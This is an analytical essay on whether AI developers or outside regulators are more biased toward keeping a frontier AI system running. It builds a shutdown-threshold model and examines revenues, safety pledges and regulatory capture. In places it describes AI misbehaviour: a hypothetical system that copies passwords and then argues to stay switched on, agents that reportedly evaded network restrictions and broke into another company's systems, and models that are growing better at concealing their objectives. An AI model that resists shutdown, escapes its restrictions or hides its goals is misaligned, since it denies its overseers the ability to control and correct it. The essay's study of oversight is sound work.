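# Are Outside Regulators or AI Developers More Biased Toward Keeping a Frontier AI System Running?

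## What it means to be biased toward keeping a system running

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, whether it is in public use or still being tested. The developer is the company that builds the system. It normally also operates the system, and so has the technical means to switch it off. An outside regulator is a public body, independent of the developer, with legal power to order the system stopped. Other industries have long used emergency stops. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes automatic systems at refineries and chemical plants that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. For AI, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) finds it unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Developers and regulators each have their own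 reasons to let a system run, and one side's reasons may be stronger.

Deciding whether to keep a system running is hardest when the evidence is mixed. For example, a frontier system might write software and sort patient records for several thousand firms and hospitals. In a few of several hundred trial runs, testers find that it copied passwords to a place it wasn't authorized to put them. Some testers think this was an early attempt to escape control, while others blame badly written instructions. When asked to explain, the system returns a long, orderly argument for leaving it on: the trials were unlike real use, a small update would remove the fault, and hospitals would lose a service they need within hours. Parts of the argument are true, and one body has to decide by evening whether to shut the system down.

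### The two errors and the shutdown threshold

That body can go wrong by stopping a system that was safe to run (a false shutdown) or by letting a dangerous system run (a missed shutdown). *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, illustrates both errors with escalators. In February 2026, a man fell at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button for no reason is also dangerous, because the steps halt at once and riders can fall. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicize its stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and it put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common, unless the people deciding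 also get better information.

How much of one error to accept in exchange for less of the other depends on what each costs. Let p be the probability, on the evidence to hand, that the system is dangerous. Let B be what everyone together loses by a false shutdown, and H what everyone together loses by a missed one. Stopping the system has an expected loss of (1 − p) × B, since the stop is a mistake only if the system was safe. Leaving it on has an expected loss of p × H. Stopping is the better choice when

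p × H > (1 − p) × B,

which rearranges to

p > B / (B + H).

The shutdown threshold is the probability of danger above which a decider stops the system. If a false shutdown causes 1 unit of harm and a missed shutdown causes 99, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. At a 2% probability of danger, leaving the system on causes 1.98 units of harm on average and stopping it causes 0.98, so the decider should stop it. At 0.5%, the figures are 0.495 and 0.995, so the decider should leave it on.

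These numbers are invented, and 1% is not meant as the right threshold for any real system. But if a missed shutdown would be far worse than a false one, the probability of danger that justifies a shutdown is far below 50%, and a body that waits for proof will act too late. Most correct shutdowns will therefore look like mistakes afterward. Of a hundred systems stopped at a 2% probability of danger, about ninety-eight would have been safe, and stopping all hundred would still have been the right policy.

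The same rule appears in the theory of medical decisions, where it gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) states it as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is what an ill patient gains from treatment and the harm is what a healthy patient suffers from it. The two formulas are identical if shutdown replaces treatment and danger replaces disease. Clinicians have not widely used the model, but it may partly describe how they choose. For *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave written cases to forty-one participants, nearly all of them practicing physicians. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, as the rule predicts. But a version of the model that combined calculation with regret and intuition fitted their choices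 better than calculation alone, even though the researchers had told them what the calculation recommended. This was a small survey about imaginary patients, and organizations may behave differently from individual doctors. Still, it gives some reason to expect that a decider's actual threshold will differ from the calculated one.

### Where the bias comes from

No real decider bears all of B or all of H. Customers, strangers and competitors bear most of both. If b is the part of B that the decider feels and h is the part of H that it feels, a decider who acts on its own losses stops the system when p exceeds b/(b + h). The decider is biased toward running if this threshold is higher than B/(B + H), and the size of the bias is the difference between the two. The threshold can also be lower, which is a bias toward stopping, as the last line of this table shows.

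| Decider | Feels from a false shutdown | Feels from a missed shutdown | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Feels half of B and very little of H | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10% |
| Feels a tenth of B and about half of H | 0.1 | 49.9 | 0.2% |

When the probability of danger is 5%, the decider with the 10% threshold leaves the system on. Everyone then loses 4.95 units on average, compared with 0.95 if the decider had stopped it. When the probability is 0.5%, the decider with the 0.2% threshold makes the opposite mistake and switches off a system that should have stayed on.

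Bias depends only on the ratio of the two shares. A decider who feels a tenth of B and a tenth of H has a threshold of 0.1/(0.1 + 9.9), which is 1% again, so its small stake produces no bias. Judging whether a body is biased therefore requires knowing both how much it would lose from a shutdown and how much of the harm would reach it if it let a dangerous system run. These losses include shame, blame, pride in one's work and fear of causing a disaster as well as money, and all of them enter b and h. The 2018 medical paper accounts for this with a variable for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease, and doubling that variable doubles the patient's threshold.

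A decider may also reach the same result less visibly, by keeping its threshold at 1% but convincing itself that a 4% danger is really 0.5%. This affects the decision just as raising the threshold would, and an outsider can rarely tell which has happened.

### Bias, information and power

A body that lets a dangerous system run may be biased toward keeping it running, or it may not have known the system was dangerous. Psychologists who study perception have a standard way to separate these two explanations, signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* summarizes. An observer's sensitivity is how well they can tell a real signal from noise. Their criterion is how much evidence they require before they answer "yes", and they can move it according to the payoffs. Comparing the rate of correct alarms with the rate of false alarms distinguishes poor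 sensitivity from a strict criterion.

Suppose that one body stops 90% of dangerous systems and 30% of safe ones, while another stops 70% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. The usual measure of sensitivity converts each rate into a distance along a bell curve and subtracts the second from the first, which gives about 1.8 for both bodies. They are equally good at recognizing danger, and the body that stops fewer systems only demands more evidence before it acts. A body that stopped 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones would score about 2.6 because it had better information. Shutdowns of frontier AI systems are much too rare to calculate these scores from real data, so an argument about bias has to rest on what each body stands to lose and on how comparable bodies have behaved in other industries.

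Developers usually have better information. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), which mostly defends the authority of business customers over their own uses of AI, concedes that a developer may see jumps in capability, or signs of biological or cyber misuse, that no customer could reliably observe in time. A regulator that learns of dangers only from the developer's reports is not much better placed to detect them than a customer. But an organization can have both good information and a strong bias, so the first to see a danger may be the one that least wants to act on it.

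A regulator's failure to stop a system is not evidence of bias if the regulator has no power to stop it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that stopping a system takes identifiable people with information, authority, independence and time. It describes a present arrangement in which companies build and decide, while independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Perez similarly finds that those with legal authority may lack the technical means to stop a system, those best placed to recognize the danger may lack both, and those who profit from the system may have no incentive to interrupt it. A fair comparison must therefore suppose that the developer and the regulator could both stop the system, and ask which would do so at the lower probability of danger.

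People who have both the information and the power to stop may still keep going. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study of pilots who find their aircraft unstable on the approach to landing. The rules require them to abandon the landing and go around, but they do so only about 3% of the time.

### Not releasing, pausing training, and withdrawing

A developer or regulator may decide not to release a finished system, to pause the training of one still being built, or to withdraw one that people already use. Public debate tends to conflate these decisions, although their downsides are quite different.

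When a company holds back a finished system, it gives up expected income and the public gives up expected benefits, but nobody has yet built anything on the product. Pausing training also takes nothing away from users, though Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. A system can still be dangerous before its public release. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in internal training and tests at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company.

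Withdrawal is the hard case, mainly because more is lost by shutting a system down once people rely on it. In *Deployment corrections*, a framework for dealing with dangerous models after release, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) warn that users may come to depend on a model's capabilities, making them difficult to restrict. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* adds that a shutdown could disrupt critical services. When a US government order led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to the recall of a product used by "hundreds of millions of people" over what the company considered a narrow flaw.

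The arithmetic partly supports the objection. If dependence raises B from 1 to 3 while H stays at 99, society's own threshold rises from 1% to about 2.9%. Being slower to withdraw a system than to refuse its release therefore does not by itself make a body biased. The body is biased only to the extent that its reluctance exceeds what users' losses justify. Nobody can measure those losses exactly, so a self-interested delay is easy to present as concern for customers.

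An abrupt stop can also do damage. Perez compares it to cutting the power at a chemical plant in mid-reaction, which may cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent. An AI system halted in the middle of its work leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and someone has to deal with each of them.

Even with better testing before release, developers would still need to be able to withdraw models. O'Brien and colleagues argue that assessment methods are young, users discover new ways of extending a model after release, and a deceptive system might behave well during testing. Yet Perez compared the safety frameworks of leading developers and found that none provides for halting a model already running.

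Full withdrawal is the last of several measures that O'Brien and colleagues describe. A developer can also block particular users, limit how often anyone may use the model, remove capabilities or forbid certain applications. Suppose that restricting a safe system does a fifth as much harm as shutting it down, and that restricting a dangerous one prevents four-fifths of the harm it would cause. With B at 1 and H at 99, restricting the system is better than doing nothing once p passes about 0.25%, and a full shutdown is better than restricting it only once p passes about 3.9%. A decider who restricts a system at 2% instead of switching it off may therefore be acting properly. That depends largely on whether the restriction prevents four-fifths of the harm, and a decider who would rather not shut down has a motive to believe that it does.

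### Two opposing views of who should hold the switch

A common view is that a developer will be slow to stop its own product, so a regulator should have the power to shut it down. O'Brien and colleagues list the financial, reputational and legal costs a developer faces when it pulls a model, and add that a careful company may fall behind less careful rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to football, where "nobody calls their own fouls". A panel convened by California's governor recommended that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to act, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Some who want regulators to have this power would also let companies sue over a needless shutdown, which would make the regulator bear some of its cost.

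The opposing view is that officials are captured, slow or political. Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments depend on the companies they regulate for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. Officials also may not want the power to shut a system down. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government turned down calls for a kill switch in September 2026. On the charge of political motives, Anthropic complained that the June order came without specific details of the security concern. The company had its own interests at stake, but it also said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process.

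Not all complaints about regulators describe a bias, in the strict sense, toward keeping a system running. Capture does, because it raises the regulator's threshold for stopping one. Slowness is a failure of capacity, and a slow regulator may still have the right threshold. Political motives can lead a regulator to spare a favored company or to punish a disfavored one whose system was safe. So even a slow and political regulator might be more willing than the developer to stop a given system.

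The case against developers is also incomplete, because it focuses on b, the money and standing a company loses by switching its product off, and tends to leave out h, the company's own loss if its system causes a catastrophe. The company might lose everything it has. Whether that is a large enough share of the total harm to bring the company's threshold down near society's depends on the size of the company and of the catastrophe.

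## What a developer loses by shutting its system down

A developer that shuts its system down immediately starts losing revenue, in exchange for protection from a harm that might never have happened. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). About $17 billion of that came between July and September, or roughly $185 million a day. OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was about $109 million a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

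Anthropic's figures come from the filings for its stock market listing. US rules require audited accounts for full years, such as the $4.59 billion for 2025, but accept unaudited ones for the months since, so the 2026 numbers are best treated as unaudited. OpenAI is still private, and its figure comes from an unnamed person who knew what it had told investors. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had not changed in two months. The two companies also count revenue differently, so any comparison is rough.

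### Income stops and the bills continue

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each unit of text the models process. Shutting down a model therefore ends the income from it. Some customers will switch to an older Anthropic model, but they may not stay for long. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Testers have also had the least time to find dangers in these models.

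A developer that shuts its system down still has bills to pay. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due within twelve months of September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). That is $194 million a day, slightly more than the company was earning. Many of the contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the computers.

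Still, a shutdown of a few weeks would probably not ruin Anthropic. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June (Dina, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026) and raised about $105 billion more in November from its listing and a private share sale. OpenAI could less easily absorb a shutdown. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI had a $10.9 billion operating loss in the third quarter alone, so the company depends on investors who expect growth.

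The more lasting loss is probably customers. Yeni Şafak notes that no leading paid model has stayed ahead for long, and that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A business that has rebuilt its software around a rival's model during an outage has little reason to rebuild it again. Dina reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, so losing a few of them would matter a great deal. The company told investors in its prospectus that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, 2026).

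Investors lower their valuations over much less than a shutdown. In early October 2026, prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. After a company briefing on its finances later that month, they cut the figure to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 145% to about 45%. Amazon and Google, which together own 28.4% of Anthropic, also rent it computers and resell its models, so a shutdown would cost them income as well as capital.

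### The people who decide own the shares

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the November listing price. If news of a shutdown cut the share price by a tenth, they would lose about $15 billion. Four of the seven can also decide how to cast a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters.

Founders' voting control could make a shutdown more or less likely. A chief executive who answers to ordinary shareholders might be fired for switching off the main product, while founders with a majority of votes can ignore shareholders' complaints. Anthropic has defended the structure by arguing that reducing AI's risks requires control in fewer hands. But the founders it protects from other shareholders are also among the company's largest shareholders.

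Some details weaken the financial motive. Anthropic's founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares eventually, and each sold about $280 million of stock in the listing. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to discount the stock. It gives directors a legal defense if they choose a costly shutdown but doesn't require them to choose one. An independent trust elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

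Research on other industries gives some reason to worry about how executives are paid. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in stock options had more product safety problems. The link was weaker where the chief executive had founded the company. An option pays its holder when the share price rises and costs nothing extra when the price collapses, whereas founders who own shares outright also lose money when the price falls. Founders may therefore be somewhat more careful than hired executives with options, but they still lose money if the share price falls because of a shutdown, just as they would after a disaster.

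### The developer's threshold

The harm from a missed shutdown mostly falls on people who own no shares in the developer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer", and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, might be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic could not cover it either. Suppose a catastrophe cost half of one year's world output, about $59 trillion. Anthropic was worth about $1.8 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, counting all the shares it may have to issue. That is about 3% of the damage, and shareholders are not normally liable for more than they invested.

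In the running example, a false shutdown costs 1 unit and a missed one costs 99, which puts society's threshold at 1%. Suppose that the developer feels 60% of the lost benefit and 3% of the harm. Its own losses are then 0.6 and 2.97, and it stops the system when

p > 0.6 / (0.6 + 2.97) ≈ 17%.

This developer keeps running a system that it ought to stop whenever the probability of danger is between 1% and 17%. The shares are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real company. The table below keeps the developer's share of the lost benefit at 60% and changes only its share of the harm.

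| Developer's share of the harm | Units of harm it feels | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.97 | 17% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 5.7% |
| 20% | 19.8 | 2.9% |
| 60% | 59.4 | 1% |

Tougher liability law might raise the share from 3% to 20%, which would remove most of the bias, but only equal shares would remove all of it.

The 60% could be too low if the developer has competitors. When customers of a withdrawn system move to a rival, society loses little because they still have something that does the job, but the developer loses everything they used to pay. Suppose society loses 1 unit from a shutdown and the developer loses 3, because 2 units of the developer's loss go to its rivals. If the developer bears 3% of the harm, its threshold then rises to about 50%.

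The example could also be too harsh on developers. A disaster large enough to kill millions might kill the founders and their families too, and most people care far more about that than about their share of world output. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That estimate is for AI as a whole, so it can't be used as the danger of any one model. Still, someone who believes it and keeps building has either accepted a very large risk or concluded that stopping alone would not reduce it.

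### "If we stop, others continue"

Many developers argue that a careful company would not reduce the risk by stopping on its own, because its rivals would soon build or sell the same thing. In their view, the public would face nearly the same danger, and the careful company would have lost its income and influence.

The shutdown rule can include this. Let r be the fraction of the harm that would happen anyway because rivals fill the gap. Stopping then prevents only (1 − r) × H, and it is the better choice when

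p > B / (B + (1 − r) × H).

With B at 1 and H at 99, society's own threshold rises from 1% to about 2% if half the harm would happen anyway, and to about 9% if nine-tenths would. If rivals would do all the harm anyway, there is no point in stopping. A developer that uses this argument isn't necessarily biased, since a neutral decision-maker with the same r would reach the same threshold.

But rivals who replace the harm will also replace much of the benefit. If another company's system takes over the software and the hospital records within a week, B shrinks too. When rivals replace the same fraction of both, the two effects cancel and society's threshold is 1% again. The competitive argument therefore needs the stronger premise that rivals would replace more of the harm than of the benefit. This could be true if they are less careful, but it is harder to believe when the developer also tells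 customers that no other product is as good.

The kind of danger the testers found also matters. If a model copied passwords because of something in its own training, a rival's model may not share the fault, and withdrawing the faulty model prevents most of the harm. If the danger comes from a capability that every leading model will soon have, such as skill at designing weapons, one company's withdrawal achieves much less. The argument is therefore stronger against one company pausing training alone than against recalling a particular faulty system.

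Delay may help even if rivals catch up. In September 2026, Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down, and Moran quotes him as writing that an extra year or two spent on safety research "could greatly reduce the risk". A single company's pause would probably achieve less. It might also persuade governments that the danger is real, or rivals might present it as proof that they are the ones who know how to build safely. There is little evidence either way, because no leading developer has closed its business over safety.

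The largest weakness of the argument is that every developer can make it. If each one continues because the others will, all of them continue, even those that would prefer a general stop. The value of r is also a guess, made by people who gain from a high one. An outside regulator can remove part of the coordination problem by ordering every developer in its territory to stop at once, although it may then worry about developers abroad.

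### A pledge to pause, and its revision

A company can guard against its own future reluctance by promising in advance to stop. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* that Anthropic had pledged to stop building its tools if it believed their capabilities had outrun its ability to control them.

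Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, an anonymous critical page, a pause now requires Anthropic's own leadership to find that two conditions hold at once, one of which is that Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds nonbinding public safety goals, regular risk reports, and outside review of those reports in some circumstances.

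Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Second, government action had been slower than Anthropic hoped. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements on its own, since the research organization RAND had judged in a study that the highest level of security against theft was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the upper levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have betrayed the purpose of the policy.

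Competition was also part of the decision. Semafor reports that an executive told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Mentat quotes the new policy as saying that a lone pause "could result in a world that is less safe". Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

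Critics thought a promise with this exception was worth little. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz lists the abandoned commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and asks how far the company broke its word. In a reaction included in the LessWrong version, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, wrote that if he had ever believed in the policy he would "probably feel pretty betrayed right now".

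Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025, before it was sure that its models had crossed the relevant threshold, and reported that the cost was reasonable. But it gave up the pledge when it expected the next requirements to be very expensive or impossible. A developer with a high threshold would behave this way, and so would a careful one that had honestly concluded that r was close to 1. The revision does show that an internal promise is weakest when keeping it is about to become expensive, because the company can withdraw it. A public regulator's rules can change too, but a company cannot change them alone.

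On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised that the company would pace the training and release of its systems for as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own and considers that a job for the whole industry. The two are compatible if the promise covers only Anthropic's individual models.

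### Two reversals at OpenAI

A company's directors may also have the legal power to stop something but find that they can't use it. On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. On paper, this board was well placed to put safety first, because it owed its duty to a mission of benefiting humanity and its independent directors held no shares.

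The people who did have money at stake undid the decision within five days. Microsoft, the company's largest investor and its supplier of computing, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board meanwhile approached Amodei about taking over as chief executive or merging the two companies, and he declined. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

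OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 was not a safety shutdown. A law firm's review, which OpenAI announced in March 2024, attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Employees may have objected mainly to a sudden, unexplained decision, and a board that could point to a dangerous test result might have kept more of their support. But the episode shows how investors and staff can defeat a board with no financial stake by threatening to take the work elsewhere. That threat would not work against a regulator whose order applied to whichever company the staff joined.

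Users can also press a developer to keep a system running. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from the ChatGPT menu, including GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warm manner. Some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Altman said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

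OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so it had little reason to hold out against the protests. It might have been firmer if it had removed the model because it was dangerous. But it gave way very quickly even though it already had a replacement, and the removal didn't last until few people still used the model. A dangerous system is more likely to need withdrawing while many people depend on it.

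### What pushes a developer to stop early

Liability most directly offsets a developer's incentive to keep its system running, because it makes the developer bear more of the harm. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm.

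Liability works best for harms the company could pay for. A developer worth $1.8 trillion can in principle compensate the victims of a $50 billion accident in full. For the $59 trillion catastrophe, a 20% share would be about $11.8 trillion, more than six times the company's value, so no court could collect it. Victims must also prove which system caused the damage, and a company that expects to escape half the claims will take only half the liability into account. The drop from 17% to 3% is therefore realistic for serious accidents but much less so for the worst disasters, unless insurance or some other fund covers what the company cannot pay.

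Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. This gives each developer a reason to want its rivals to be careful. But because rivals also absorb part of the damage from a developer's own mistake, the developer has less reason to be careful itself.

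Business customers can push a developer toward a shutdown or away from one. A hospital group that learned its AI system had been copying passwords would probably want it off that day, and a developer that hid the problem could permanently lose the contract. The same hospital group would be angry if the system were shut down over a fault that turned out to be harmless. Large customers are therefore likely to support a shutdown when the danger is to them, but much less likely when it is to strangers.

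Staff are often the first to see a problem, and they can refuse to work on a project, warn the public or resign. Anthropic told investors that some people inside the company share the concern about existential risk. But staff at Anthropic and OpenAI own shares, and the listing was expected to make thousands of current and former Anthropic employees millionaires on paper. Those who object most strongly may be the first to leave, which would leave behind people who are less likely to object.

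A developer's direct knowledge of its system should also help it stop early, but that advantage may be shrinking. By September 2026, Claude models were writing 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Mint. Nolan reports that the company warned it could lose sight of its own operations as it relies more on them. It added that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they were safe might decline. Both OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work in 2026 after incidents, so commercial incentives do not always prevent a pause.

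Product recalls offer the closest large body of evidence on companies acting early, though the findings on stock prices are mixed. *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?* (Chen, Ganesan and Liu, 2009) found that share prices fell further for companies that recalled consumer products proactively than for those that responded more passively. It attributed the difference to investors taking a prompt recall as a sign that the problem must be very expensive. An AI developer that withdrew a model on a 2% suspicion could expect a similar reaction, since investors would wonder what else it knew.

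*Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2017) found that the market punished carmakers for delaying recalls. The two results may be compatible, because these carmakers were already under investigation by the US safety regulator. Once an outsider has made a problem public, a recall reveals less and waiting looks worse. The study also found that carmakers took longer to recall when the problem was more severe. Severe defects may take longer to investigate, and they usually cost more to fix. But the shutdown rule implies the opposite, because a company should need less evidence to act when the possible harm is larger.

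## Regulators' ties to the industry they oversee

An outside regulator earns no revenue from a frontier AI system, so it doesn't face the commercial losses that make a developer more reluctant to shut the system down. But its officials rely on the industry for information and cooperation, and some will want to work there. Economists and political scientists have studied such ties for more than fifty years, mostly in older industries such as banking.

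Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so contact with an industry is not enough. The definition excludes a regulator that listens to a developer and then correctly leaves a safe system on, as well as one that misses a danger through its own incompetence.

### How an industry captures its regulator

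In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They can do this because a firm has much more at stake in a ruling than an individual member of the public. One ruling may cost a firm millions of dollars, so the firm pays people to follow the matter and press its case. Each member of the public gains or loses very little, and most never hear about the ruling.

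A shutdown decision would have the same structure. If a system has a 1% chance of causing a $59 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is about $74 for each of the world's eight billion people. A month's shutdown would cost Anthropic about $5.5 billion at its recent rate of income. The public's combined stake is about a hundred times larger than the company's, but each person's share is too small to justify hiring a lobbyist.

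Another economist, Sam Peltzman, refined the theory in 1976. In his model, the regulator wants political support from both the industry and its customers, and will give up some support from one to gain support from the other. The industry gets more than it should but rarely everything it wants, because at some point favoring it further would lose the regulator more support from the public than it gained from the industry. A captured regulator would then have a shutdown threshold above society's but below the developer's. The model also implies that capture is weakest when the public is paying attention, as it would be after an AI disaster but perhaps not when testers report a few odd results.

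Regulators may also defer to firms because the firms know more. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that officials in a complex technical field find it hard not to rely on the expertise of the companies they oversee. This can happen even when officials want nothing from the industry. If a developer reports a 4% risk as 0.5%, an official who relies on that figure will leave the system running, even if they apply the correct shutdown threshold of 1%. Wei and colleagues add that companies can influence which problems officials discuss, choose what information reaches them, or send them more than they can read.

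Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook. ProMarket describes how this might happen at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Its enforcement lawyers deal constantly with the lawyers who defend companies and hardly ever with those who sue on behalf of investors, so they may absorb the defense lawyers' hostility to such lawsuits. An AI regulator's staff would similarly spend their days with developers' engineers and seldom meet the people a dangerous system might harm.

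Suppose that an official feels a tenth of the loss from either error, which gives the correct threshold of 1%. If capture, through the hope of a job or the fear of a quarrel, doubles the official's loss from a false shutdown from 0.1 units to 0.2, the threshold rises to about 2%. For the official to be as reluctant as the illustrative developer, whose threshold is 17%, that loss would have to rise twentyfold, from 0.1 units to about 2.

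But this assumes that the official would feel a good part of the loss from a disaster. An official who owns no shares, faces no lawsuits and expects someone else to take the blame might feel only 0.5 of the 99 units. The threshold would then be 17% even if the official had no hope of an industry job. So capture matters most when a regulator has little to lose by missing a danger.

### Two accounts of the revolving door

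The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates. It is the easiest tie to study because career moves are recorded, but there are two opposite accounts of its effect, which *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) calls rent seeking and human capital. In the rent-seeking account, firms hire former officials for their connections and influence, so an ambitious official will go easy on possible employers. In the human capital account, firms hire them for their skill, so an ambitious official will be tougher in order to master the rules and win hard cases.

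An official who hopes to work for an AI developer could be biased for or against a shutdown. The official may hesitate to switch off the developer's main product, but may also want to be known for catching a flaw that the developer's own testers missed.

Investors seem to value former regulators. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, a study of US financial firms from 2001 to 2015, found that on the day a firm announced it had hired one as an executive, its share price rose about 0.6% more than the industry's. Either connections or expertise could explain the increase, so researchers have to look at what officials did while still in office to tell the two explanations apart.

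### Patent examiners, SEC lawyers and bank supervisors

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide which inventions get patents. Many examiners later join the law firms that file the applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than one million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that went on to hire them. A tendency for lenient examiners to leave can't explain the difference, because it also appears when comparing one examiner's decisions on different firms. Examiners also couldn't pick easy applications from their future employers, because the office assigns applications within each technical group more or less at random.

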